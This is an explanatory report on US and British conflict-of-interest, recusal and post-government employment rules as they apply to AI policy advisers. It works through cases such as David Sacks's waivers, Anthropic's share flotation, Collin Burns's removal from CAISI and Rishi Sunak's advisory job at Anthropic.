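Officials must add the holdings of their spouse and minor children to their own. If an adviser owns $14,000 of Microsoft stock and her husband owns $12,000, their combined $26,000 is $1,000 over the limit for a general AI threshold that would affect Microsoft, although each holding alone is far below it.

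The $50,000 limit on combined holdings matters for AI because almost any computation threshold would affect the same few companies. An adviser with $20,000 each in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft is within the limit for each company but holds $60,000 in total, so she must recuse herself, sell at least $10,000 of stock or obtain a waiver. If she were deciding whether one of Google's models was covered, Alphabet would be a party and she could hold no more than $15,000 of its stock.

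Unlike the test for an individual waiver, these limits don't depend on the adviser's wealth. A $30,000 holding disqualifies both a billionaire and a graduate student, though it could be most of what the student owns.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November 2026. Until then, no exemption covered small holdings of them, so an adviser who owned one share would have needed a waiver to help set a threshold that affected the company. The ordinary limits applied after that date.

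Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). An adviser who bought 300 of them would have paid $24,900, just under the $25,000 limit for general matters. But the limit depends on market value, so she would have exceeded it once the price reached $83.34. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that by 4 December they were trading 45% above the offer price.

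| | Price per share | Value of 300 shares | Most shares allowed for a general threshold | Most shares allowed for a decision about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $24,900 | 301 | 180 |
| First trade | $111.50 | $33,450 | 224 | 134 |
| First close | $97.17 | $29,151 | 257 | 154 |
| 4 December | about $120.35 | about $36,100 | 207 | 124 |

The adviser was therefore over the limit from the first trade. To keep working on a general threshold on 4 December, she would have had to sell 93 of her 300 shares, assuming her family owned no others.

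An official whose holding starts below a limit can cross it later if the share price rises. *Conflicts of Interest* (1997), a pamphlet from the Office of Government Ethics, tells federal employees to stop work as soon as they realise that a holding has grown too large. They can resume once they have sold the excess or received a waiver. The limit for matters involving specific parties was only $5,000 at the time, but the principle is the same. An adviser near the limit who holds shares as volatile as Anthropic's would need to check the price before each meeting, and would be wiser to sell some shares in advance.

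Advisers cannot always sell their shares. Companies that go public commonly bar employees and early investors from selling for several months, and an adviser bound by such an agreement would have to recuse herself or seek a waiver until it expired. The exemption mainly helps small investors and is too small for most people who were at a lab early on, since their shares may be worth millions. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to Forlini, and its shareholders would then go through the same change.

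### David Sacks

In December 2024, Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served as an unpaid special government employee, which let him keep his job at Craft while he helped shape policy for industries in which he and the firm had invested.

Sacks received two waivers. The first, dated 5 March 2025, concerned cryptocurrency. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, it covered conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This let him help write rules for the whole industry, but did not allow him to work on a matter in which one of his own companies was a party. The Lever also noted that Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier. The office cannot veto a waiver, but the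 firing removed a critic with standing to object.

The second waiver covered AI. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates it to June 2025, while a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), dates both waivers to March. In both waivers, the White House argued that Sacks's remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

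The crypto memo recorded that Sacks and Craft had disposed of more than $200 million of digital assets and related investments, of which at least $85 million was his own. He also gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to the White House, he had sold or was selling over 99% of the AI holdings that might pose a conflict.

The Times counted 708 technology investments that he kept, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, an NPR report published by The Public's Radio, likewise found that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI company. The Times found that his filings classed 438 of the investments as holdings in software or hardware companies, although those companies promoted themselves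 as AI businesses. That classification could exclude hundreds of companies from the calculation of how much he had sold.

The two sets of numbers could both be right even under the same definitions. For example, an investor with $100 million in listed AI stocks and stakes worth $2,000 each in 449 young companies could sell only the listed stocks, disposing of 99.1% of the total by value while keeping all 449 stakes. Venture capitalists buy such stakes because one or two may grow a hundredfold or more in value, so their current value is a poor guide to what the investor stands to gain. Sacks's public filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes, so outsiders could not do this calculation for his portfolio.

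Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who specialises in government ethics, has been Sacks's most prominent critic. She said of the crypto waiver, "This is graft," and later called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous and objective analysis. In an NPR interview carried by Lakeshore Public Media (2025), she compared the arrangement to "a presidential pardon in advance", because the government was telling Sacks it would not prosecute him for conduct that would ordinarily break the conflict-of-interest law.

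On *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, Sacks dismissed the questions about conflicts. His spokeswoman told the Times that the accusation was false and that he had followed the rules for special government employees. She also said that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI company he should sell his stakes in, and that government service had cost him money.

Clark's comparison with a pardon is somewhat unfair, because Congress wrote the waiver into section 208 and it protects only officials who have disclosed their interests. Her complaint about the quality of the analysis is stronger. The White House wanted Sacks's advice, and it also decided that his investments were insubstantial, without needing any independent body to agree. His sales are evidence that he gave something up, but they do not settle whether he should have made policy while holding stakes in hundreds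 of the companies it affected. Nobody has shown that a particular holding changed a particular decision, though the law does not require such proof.

### The 130-day dispute

In its September 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office asked how Sacks was staying within the 130-day limit for special government employees while holding such a prominent job.

Between Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 and the letter of 16 September, there were 172 weekdays, including public holidays. An adviser who worked every weekday would have used up his 130 days by 18 July. Sacks could have stayed within the limit only if he had worked on no more than about three weekdays in four, and never at weekends. A few hours of work can count as a full day, although trivial tasks such as answering a brief email generally do not count.

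Whether an adviser is a special government employee depends on how many days the agency expected, in good faith, that he would work when it appointed him, so exceeding 130 days does not automatically make him a regular employee. If he unexpectedly works 140 days, he can usually keep his status for that year, but the agency should not repeat the same estimate when it renews the appointment. Sacks's status therefore depends partly on how many days he worked and partly on whether the White House ever genuinely expected the president's chief AI adviser to be part-time.

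Sacks left the role in March 2026 and said he was no longer a special government employee. AI Directory's *David Sacks leaves White House AI crypto role after SGE limit* links his departure to the 130-day limit for such employees. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

### The president's council and the new AI czar

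The council members named in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Several have very large holdings in companies that train frontier models or sell the chips used to train them.

Much of the council's work is probably too broad for section 208 to apply, but a proposal to change a computation threshold would affect a small group of companies, including some members' own companies.

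Past presidents have generally appointed the council's members as special government employees. If Zuckerberg and Huang have that status, they would need to leave such a discussion or obtain a waiver because of the stock they own. Section 208 would not apply to them if the White House treated them as industry representatives instead. Sacks's obligations as co-chair also depend on how the White House classifies him.

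In October 2026 the administration named Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as its AI czar. The title has no fixed meaning in ethics law. If Clayton is a regular employee, he can apply to defer tax on the gains from shares he has to sell to avoid a conflict. Special government employees are not eligible for this deferral, so they have a financial reason to ask for a waiver instead of selling, especially if they invested early in an AI lab and would owe tax on a large gain.

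### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

Britain had faced a similar problem on a smaller scale in June 2023, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. Two months before his appointment, Hogarth had called for a slower race toward very powerful AI in a Financial Times essay, where he also disclosed that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic and the defence company Helsing.

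As a shareholder in Anthropic, he might have wanted light regulation, but in his essay he wanted governments to restrain the leading labs. Critics could accuse him of favouring the industry or of being an alarmist, and some had their own reasons to want a different chair. Selling his investments would not have removed the concern about his published opinions.

The government said Hogarth had agreed to measures to manage his conflicts, including selling relevant holdings. Britain has no close equivalent of section 208 for advisers to central government. Departments instead negotiate terms with each appointee under general codes of conduct. They can tailor terms to an unusual portfolio, but outsiders have less to check because there is no published dollar limit or standard form of waiver. Hogarth's terms were still stricter than Sacks's in one respect, because the government had him sell his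 stakes in the leading labs. His taskforce also could not set a binding threshold, so any private gain from its advice would have been less direct.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Financial interests can also favour stricter rules. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose campaigning arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and required those developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

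While the legislature was debating the bill, Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded that tests AI models and protects them from attack. Critics argued that he was promoting a law that would create customers for his own business. The incentive was plausible because a lower threshold would have covered more developers, and more of them would have needed audits or security tools. It was also uncertain because developers could have hired another company, and Gray Swan would have had to qualify as an auditor or sell them other services.

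Hendrycks announced in July 2024 that he would give up his stake and remain an unpaid adviser to the company. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to sell their AI investments too. This was a fair demand for consistency, since many of them had far more money at stake, but their conflicts would not have excused his.

No conflict-of-interest law required him to sell his stake. Section 208 and California's Political Reform Act did not apply to him because he was campaigning as a private citizen. If he had been a state or federal official drafting the threshold, the stake could have disqualified him. Selling it would have ended the financial conflict under either law, and his unpaid advisory role would not normally have created a new one under section 208.

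## Moving from AI labs into government

An adviser who sells her shares in her former lab ends her financial stake in it, but not her other ties to it. One federal ethics rule restricts government employees for a year after they leave a company, and another restricts them for two years if the company gave them an unusual parting payment. Neither rule normally covers work on a general AI threshold.

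### The one-year impartiality rule

The first rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), applies to matters involving specific parties. A federal employee has a "covered relationship" with anyone she has worked for in the past year, including as a director, trustee, consultant or contractor. If that former employer is a party to a matter, she must consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. If so, she should stay out of it unless an ethics official clears her.

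The one-year recusal period starts when an adviser leaves the company, so someone who takes six months off before joining the government has only six months of recusal left. Selling shares in the company does not shorten it. In one official example, an engineer resigns as vice president of an electronics company, cuts all financial ties with it and joins the Federal Aviation Administration. A reasonable person would still be likely to question his impartiality if he helped run a contract on which the company was a subcontractor.

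A catch-all provision with no time limit can also cover friendships. In another example, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a jet engine that a lifelong best friend is in charge of promoting for the manufacturer. The two have no covered relationship, but the employee could justifiably decide to step aside. A government tester whose best friend is leading a model's launch is in much the same position, however long ago the tester left the lab.

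A designated agency official can lift the one-year restriction if the government's interest in the employee's participation outweighs the concern about appearances. The official may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee would have and how hard it would be to reassign the work, but not the employee's reputation for honesty. Considering how hard the work is to reassign favours people with rare skills.

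The result can vary from task to task. A new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission might not get permission to investigate insider trading at the brokerage she just left, but might be allowed to review one of its routine filings. The official has to put an authorization in writing only if the employee asks, whereas a section 208 waiver must be written. Outsiders may therefore never learn that an agency has lifted the rule.

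### Payments from a former employer

The second rule applies to "covered payments", which the regulations used to call "extraordinary payments". These are payments worth more than $10,000 that a company decides to make after learning that someone may be going into government, and that fall outside its normal pay and benefits. In the standard example, a company's board votes to give a vice president $50,000 when the Senate confirms her as an ambassador. The $50,000 is a covered payment, but the severance pay she would have received anyway is not.

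For two years after receiving an extraordinary payment from a former employer, an official must stay out of matters in which that employer is a party (Code of Federal Regulations, *Extraordinary payments from former employers*, 2021). The restriction applies automatically, even if no reasonable person would question the official's impartiality.

The two-year rule is also harder to lift than the one-year rule. The head of the agency, or an official with delegated authority, must find in writing that the payment was too small to make a reasonable person question the adviser's impartiality. An agency can cite a strong need for her expertise as a reason to lift the one-year rule, but not the two-year rule.

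### A researcher who leaves in January

Suppose a researcher leaves a frontier lab on 15 January 2026, sells her shares and joins a federal agency in the spring. In June the agency asks for her advice.

| Task in June 2026 | If she received only her normal pay | If the lab also gave her a special $50,000 payment on the day she left |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a general computation threshold | May take part | May take part |
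| Help decide whether her former lab's model is covered | Should normally recuse until 15 January 2027, unless authorized | Must recuse until 15 January 2028, unless the agency waives the two-year rule; the one-year rule also applies until 15 January 2027 |
| Help decide whether a rival lab's model is covered | Usually may take part, but should consider appearances | The same |

The top row follows because a general rulemaking does not involve specific parties, as *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, an archived page from the Office of Government Ethics, confirms. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) gives the example of an Interior Department employee who received an extraordinary payment from a coal mine operator. She cannot help decide whether that company must restore a particular mining site, but she can help draft a restoration law that affects every coal mine.

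Under these rules, the researcher could not normally help decide in June whether her former lab's largest model was above the threshold, but she could recommend moving the threshold to just above that model. Moving the threshold might be worth far more to the lab. A threshold set at a round number would probably still count as a general rule, even if it happened to suit the lab.

Her supervisor can still keep her off the work. According to a note to the current regulations, reproduced by the website CustomsMobile, managers may withhold assignments over appearance concerns that the impartiality rules do not cover. The note sets no standard for managers to follow, so two supervisors could treat the same researcher differently without either breaking a rule.

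### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. The Washington Post reported that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). One anonymous source told the Post that officials had asked him to resign that afternoon.

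*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The outlet later corrected the article, which had originally said that Burns would leave CAISI.

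The Post's version looks more likely, though it relies on anonymous sources. Officials would have had no need to ask Burns to resign if he had never held the job. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also says that the director "was hired and then fired within days". The two accounts are partly compatible, since new employees often have paperwork to finish after their first day.

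Those people said that officials were concerned about Burns's work at Anthropic and that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance. According to Hansen, in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the administration was then in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* noted that no other AI company, Chinese companies included, had faced equivalent sanctions.

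Burns had a conflict of interest that had to be managed. He had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, so the one-year rule would normally have kept him out of matters involving the company until about April 2027. At the time, CAISI was assessing the security risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. A director who could not oversee those tests would have been unable to do an important part of the job, so an agency could reasonably have preferred someone else.

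However, the department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said Burns had moved across the country and given up valuable Anthropic stock. If recusal was the problem, the department could have ruled him out before he did so. The public statements about his replacement did not mention recusal. The same White House had let David Sacks make AI policy while he kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies. The decision to replace Burns looks more like part of a political dispute with one company than an attempt to control conflicts of interest, although no official has explained it fully on the record.

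A neutral rule would have treated Burns like a recruit from any other lab. He would have sold his shares and stayed out of Anthropic matters for a year, while a deputy with no recent tie to the company handled them. He could have worked on general standards and on OpenAI's models, since he had left OpenAI more than a year earlier. If the government thought that CAISI's director must be able to oversee tests of every leading model, it could have adopted a stricter rule that excluded anyone who had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or any other frontier lab in the past year.

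### Paul Christiano

The earlier appointment of Paul Christiano drew a different kind of objection. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had threatened to resign if he joined the new US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The sources also said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was behind the appointment, and one alleged that the agency had rushed it.

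The staff reportedly feared that the institute would become less objective because of Christiano's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and with longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a priority. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was extremely qualified for some of the institute's tasks, such as assessing chemical and biological risks. Kaushik also understood why scientists used to well-grounded measurement might be uneasy about tests for hypothetical dangers.

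Raimondo appointed him head of AI safety that April. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would be responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. He had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI. Ars Technica found no public sign that anyone was resigning in protest, and the department would not comment on staffing, so it remains unclear how widespread the opposition was.

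Christiano's beliefs were not a conflict of interest under the impartiality rule. A note to the rule says it should not be read as barring employees from a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. His colleagues could still argue that he would choose the wrong tests, but recusing him from one company's affairs would not have resolved that dispute about his scientific judgement.

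He also had a more conventional tie, which the reported objections did not mention. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024, when he stepped down to take the government job, according to a company notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust, which can elect some of the company's directors, as an independent body of five trustees.

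Under the one-year rule, Christiano had a covered relationship with the trust until April 2025. The trust is legally separate from Anthropic, so it is debatable whether he also had a covered relationship with the company. But a reasonable person might well question whether someone who had just helped oversee Anthropic should test its models, and the rule's catch-all provision covers such concerns. The one-year rule did not apply to his earlier work at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. Employees generally do not have to publish their recusals, so outsiders cannot easily check how he and the institute handled his tie to Anthropic.

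### How Britain recruits from labs

Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited from labs more openly. In 2023 and 2024 it hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind for two of its most senior technical posts. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, including an allowance for scarce skills, far above normal civil service pay for similar grades.

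The institute is part of a government department, so its permanent staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any business interests or shareholdings, including those of close family, that they could further through their official position. They must follow the department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing these interests, and they cannot take part in decisions that could affect the value of their own investments. For senior posts, departments commonly warn candidates that they may have to give up conflicting interests and that the government may publish the others.

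These rules cover current interests more clearly than past jobs. The code sets no fixed period when a former DeepMind employee must avoid DeepMind's models. Civil servants have a general duty to be objective and impartial, and managers decide what that requires in each case. Managers can set a recusal longer than the American one-year period if a recruit had a central role at a lab, or shorter if she worked on something unrelated. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the institute does this well because they don't know the terms it has agreed with each recruit.

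### The case for and against hiring from labs

The first argument for hiring from labs is that experts are scarce. After news of possible mass layoffs at NIST in early 2025, the Center for AI Policy argued in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* that most of the agency's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector. The group campaigned for stronger regulation and had an interest in keeping those experts at NIST, but its point is plausible.

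A former lab researcher may also know unpublished details, such as how much computation goes into reinforcement learning or which prompts bring out abilities that a standard test misses. She may be able to predict how a developer would reorganize its training to stay below a threshold. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law limit what she can reveal about her old employer, but she can still use her general skills and ask every company better questions.

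Pay makes AI lab researchers hard for government to recruit. Most federal salaries cannot exceed about $200,000, while leading labs offer some researchers several times that amount, before counting shares. Government therefore has to attract them in other ways, such as through the importance of the work. Those who accept a large pay cut may be unusually public-spirited, or they may expect to earn the money back later, and it is hard for government to tell which.

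Hiring from AI labs may bias an agency even if the recruits are honest. People who have spent years at labs may share assumptions about which risks are serious and what a developer can reasonably afford. If most of an agency's technical staff have this background, they may never consider an approach that the labs dislike. The one-year rule cannot prevent this because it applies to individuals and specific companies. Some recruits may instead be biased against the labs, particularly if they left after a quarrel.

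A further reason for rival companies to object is that they may be showing unreleased models to people who recently worked for a competitor. Labs give CAISI and the British institute access largely by choice, so a lab that distrusts the testers might share less. The one-year rule offers little protection, because a former Anthropic employee can usually work on OpenAI's models from their first day.

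On balance, the case for hiring from labs is stronger for testing than for work where one person's judgement largely determines a threshold. Testers who lack expertise could make serious mistakes, and other scientists can repeat a test. An agency can also reduce the risk of bias by recruiting from several labs and from universities, so that no single company's former staff dominate a decision.

### Chris Fall and the White House

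Fall, who replaced Burns, came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, rather than from a frontier lab. He had spent nearly four years there, after a career that included the White House science office and the Office of Naval Research. The one-year rule could still have applied to him, since MITRE runs a cybersecurity research centre for NIST, but he had no obvious stake in where an AI threshold was set.

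He resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had not said so when it announced it in April. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

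By then the White House was taking closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

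The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The centre had also stopped publishing its test reports, and Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, according to ABC News.

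These events concern independence from politicians rather than from industry. Recusal and divestment address ties to companies. They would not protect a tester whose superiors wanted her to soften a finding, because those superiors might have no ties to any lab. Other rules protect against that pressure, such as a fixed term for the director, limits on dismissal and a right to publish results without political approval.

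The two kinds of independence can affect each other. Section 208 doesn't cover lab executives who talk to the president informally, so a centre controlled by the White House could come under industry influence even if none of its staff had ever worked for a lab. The loss of public reports also gives companies more control over what people hear. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after about two weeks, Anthropic itself announced that the centre's researchers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*).

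Complete independence from politicians would not be desirable either. Politicians should decide how much risk a country accepts, because that is a political question and voters can't remove a laboratory scientist who answers it badly. But what a model can do is a factual matter, and elected officials have no better claim than an AI lab to edit the findings. Ministers or presidents can ignore a test result and take responsibility for doing so, provided the testers are free to publish the result. Britain's institute has no statutory guarantee of this freedom, since it also sits inside a department run by a minister, but civil service rules on impartiality and appointment on merit give its staff some protection.

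## Moving from government to AI labs

A federal official who drafts an AI threshold can join a frontier lab days later. Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, the main law on jobs after government, limits what she may say to the government for the lab but does not bar her from working there. Britain's rules can restrict the job itself, but breaking them carries no legal penalty.

### The bans in section 207

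Four of the law's bans matter most for AI advisers. All of them cover attempts to influence the government on behalf of someone else.

| Ban | Who faces it | What it forbids | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | All former employees | Contacting the executive branch or federal courts about a matter involving specific parties that the person worked on personally and substantially | The life of the matter |
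| Supervisory | All former employees | The same contact about a matter that fell under the person's authority in their last year, even if they did no work on it | Two years |
| Senior | Senior employees | Contacting their former agency about any official action | One year |
| Very senior | Cabinet secretaries and a few others of similar rank | Contacting their former agency, or top officials anywhere in the executive branch, about any official action | Two years |

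The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) sets out the permanent, supervisory and senior bans and the maximum sentence of five years in prison for violating them. A law firm's guide, *Hiring From the Federal Government*, describes the longer ban for very senior officials.

The permanent and supervisory bans are narrower than section 208, which also covers general rules for a small class of companies. An official who owns shares in an AI lab may therefore have to stay out of a threshold decision while in office but be free to lobby on the same threshold after leaving.

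A civilian official at the Commerce Department counts as senior if her base pay is at least $197,220. Base pay excludes the extra money federal staff receive for working in expensive cities, so most of CAISI's scientists probably don't count as senior. The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) lists no one-year contact ban for non-senior employees. The ban also doesn't apply to special government employees with senior pay who worked fewer than 60 days in their final year.

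The one-year ban usually covers only the part of a department where the person worked. The Commerce Department treats NIST, CAISI's parent body, as a separate agency from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A senior official could leave CAISI for Anthropic and immediately lobby the bureau about export controls on the company's models, provided she had neither worked on those controls nor supervised anyone who did. The ban covers the whole department only for Senate-confirmed presidential appointees.

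### Three officials who join the same lab

Suppose a negotiator, her manager and a drafter all leave CAISI for the same lab on 30 June 2026. The negotiator agreed the terms on which CAISI tests the lab's models. The manager had authority over the negotiation but took no part in it. The drafter wrote a general computation threshold. All three earned less than the pay level that defines senior employees.

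| Request to NIST on the lab's behalf | Negotiator | Manager | Drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the testing agreement | Never | Not until 30 June 2028 | Allowed |
| Raise the general threshold | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Decide that the lab's next model is below the threshold | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Any of them who had earned senior pay would also have to wait until 30 June 2027 to make any of these requests.

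*Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the example of a Food and Drug Administration employee who drafts a rule requiring companies to get approval before they sell a certain type of medical device. She knows that only three or four companies make or are developing such a device, but the rule does not involve specific parties because other manufacturers could still enter the market. She may therefore later represent one of the companies on the final rule, and even on how the agency applies it in a particular case. A computation threshold is also open to new companies, so its drafter has the same freedom.

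Treating the negotiator more strictly makes some sense, because she knows which terms the government would have conceded and would be changing sides in the same negotiation. A general rule is public, and many people who work on one know no company secrets. But the drafter of an AI threshold may know which evidence for the number was weakest, and a small change to the number could be worth more to the lab than anything in its testing agreement.

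The boundary between the two kinds of work is not always obvious, and other examples in the regulation help to locate it:

- **Amendments.** Changing or extending a contract usually continues the same matter, while a separate new contract is usually a different one. The negotiator probably could not ask CAISI to extend the agreement to the lab's next model, but she might be able to discuss a wholly new agreement.
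- **Early talks.** A matter can begin before anyone files or signs anything. Officials who helped a drug company design the studies for a future application cannot represent the company when it applies. Detailed talks with a lab about how to test an unreleased model would probably count too.
- **Non-binding advice.** A special government employee who sat on a committee reviewing one university's grant proposal faces the permanent ban on that grant, although the committee could only recommend. An outside expert who advised that a named model was above a threshold would be in the same position.
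- **Lawsuits.** A former mine-safety official may lobby on a general regulation that she helped write. If she also helped defend it against a trade association's lawsuit, she can never represent the association in that case.
- **Rules that grow out of one case.** An investigator uncovers one grantee's accounting fraud, and the agency then proposes a rule against the practice for all grantees. He may represent other grantees who oppose the rule. By the same logic, a scientist who found a dangerous ability in one lab's model could later lobby on a threshold that the government based on her finding.

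### What former officials may still do

Even the negotiator can help the lab with its testing agreement, as long as she does not contact the government herself. In one of the regulation's examples, a former official who managed a research contract joins the contractor. She writes a paper telling her new employer whom to contact at her old agency and what to say to get more money and settle a dispute. This is legal, but she would break the law if she attended a meeting with the agency to strengthen the company's case, even if she never spoke. She would also break it by sending the agency the paper under a colleague's name if she intended the agency to know that it was hers.

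The bans do not cover contact with Congress. The week after she leaves, a former official can ask senators to write a different threshold into law. She can also ask state legislators, who are not federal employees, including those in California and New York, where the legislatures control the 10^26 thresholds. She may argue her employer's case in a newspaper, or at a large conference that has no federal sponsor and many attendees from outside the government.

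Another exception, particularly suited to technical experts, lets former officials give the government scientific or technological information if they follow an agency's procedures or obtain a certification. Without that permission, supplying facts alone can break the law. A former Food and Drug Administration doctor who sends the agency trial data for his new employer's drug is seeking approval for it, even if he makes no argument. Training logs that a lab submits to show that its model is below a threshold would serve a similar purpose.

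These gaps exist mostly because Congress wanted to stop former officials from using their old colleagues' trust to win favours, but chose not to stop them from using their expertise. For a lab interested in thresholds, however, that expertise may be more useful than access to former colleagues. A former adviser who knows how officials count computation can help the lab plan a training run or write a persuasive submission without ever contacting those officials.

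### No presidential pledge

Presidents have sometimes made their political appointees promise more than section 207 requires. Joe Biden's 2021 pledge lengthened the one-year contact ban to two years and extended it to senior White House staff, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Biden Issues Ethics Executive Order for Appointees*. His appointees also agreed not to lobby senior executive-branch officials until the administration ended or two years had passed, whichever came later.

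No pledge of this kind appears to be in force now. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order the day he returned to office in January 2025. The Commerce Department's March 2026 guide for departing senior officials covers political appointees but lists no pledge. Watchdog groups have urged Trump to bring one back, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. Trump's first-term pledge included a five-year ban on lobbying one's former agency, but he cancelled it just before he left office in 2021, and a pledge that can be cancelled this way gives little assurance about what appointees will do afterwards.

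### Britain's Business Appointment Rules

In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules, which have no basis in statute, require ministers and senior civil servants to ask for advice before they take an outside job within two years of leaving office. The advice can include a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or limits on what the person does in the new job.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments used to advise former ministers and the most senior officials. The government abolished it on 13 October 2025. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior civil servants and special advisers. Departments still decide for their other staff.

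The committee could do little about a breach except publish a letter. In 2023 it found that Boris Johnson had clearly broken the rules by asking for its advice only half an hour before the Daily Mail announced him as a columnist, but he kept the column. Since the 2025 changes, the government has said it will ask former ministers to repay their severance pay after a serious breach. That payment is a quarter of a minister's annual salary, much less than a frontier lab can offer. Nobody can be prosecuted for breaking the rules.

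### Rishi Sunak and Anthropic

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' advice to Rishi Sunak, among its last, shows how the British approach differs from section 207. The former prime minister wanted to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and planned to give the money to a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee's *Business appointment application* (2025) considered whether the job might look like a reward, what he knew and whom he could influence.

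The committee found no sign of a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic's chief executive at a roundtable in May 2023 but had not met the company one-to-one. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic.

He had, however, made AI a priority. He had driven the 2023 AI Safety Summit, launched the AI Safety Institute and introduced a competition law that affects AI companies. The committee thought these policies might have benefited a company like Anthropic, directly or indirectly, and counted them as a reason for caution. An American official with the same record might face no permanent ban, because none of these decisions was specific to one company.

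Sunak had been out of office for 14 months and the government had changed, which made much of his inside knowledge out of date, but the committee doubted that anyone could show that all of it was. It worried more about influence, because governments were deciding how to regulate AI amid heavy lobbying. It concluded that people would inevitably see any contact he initiated with the UK government for Anthropic as lobbying.

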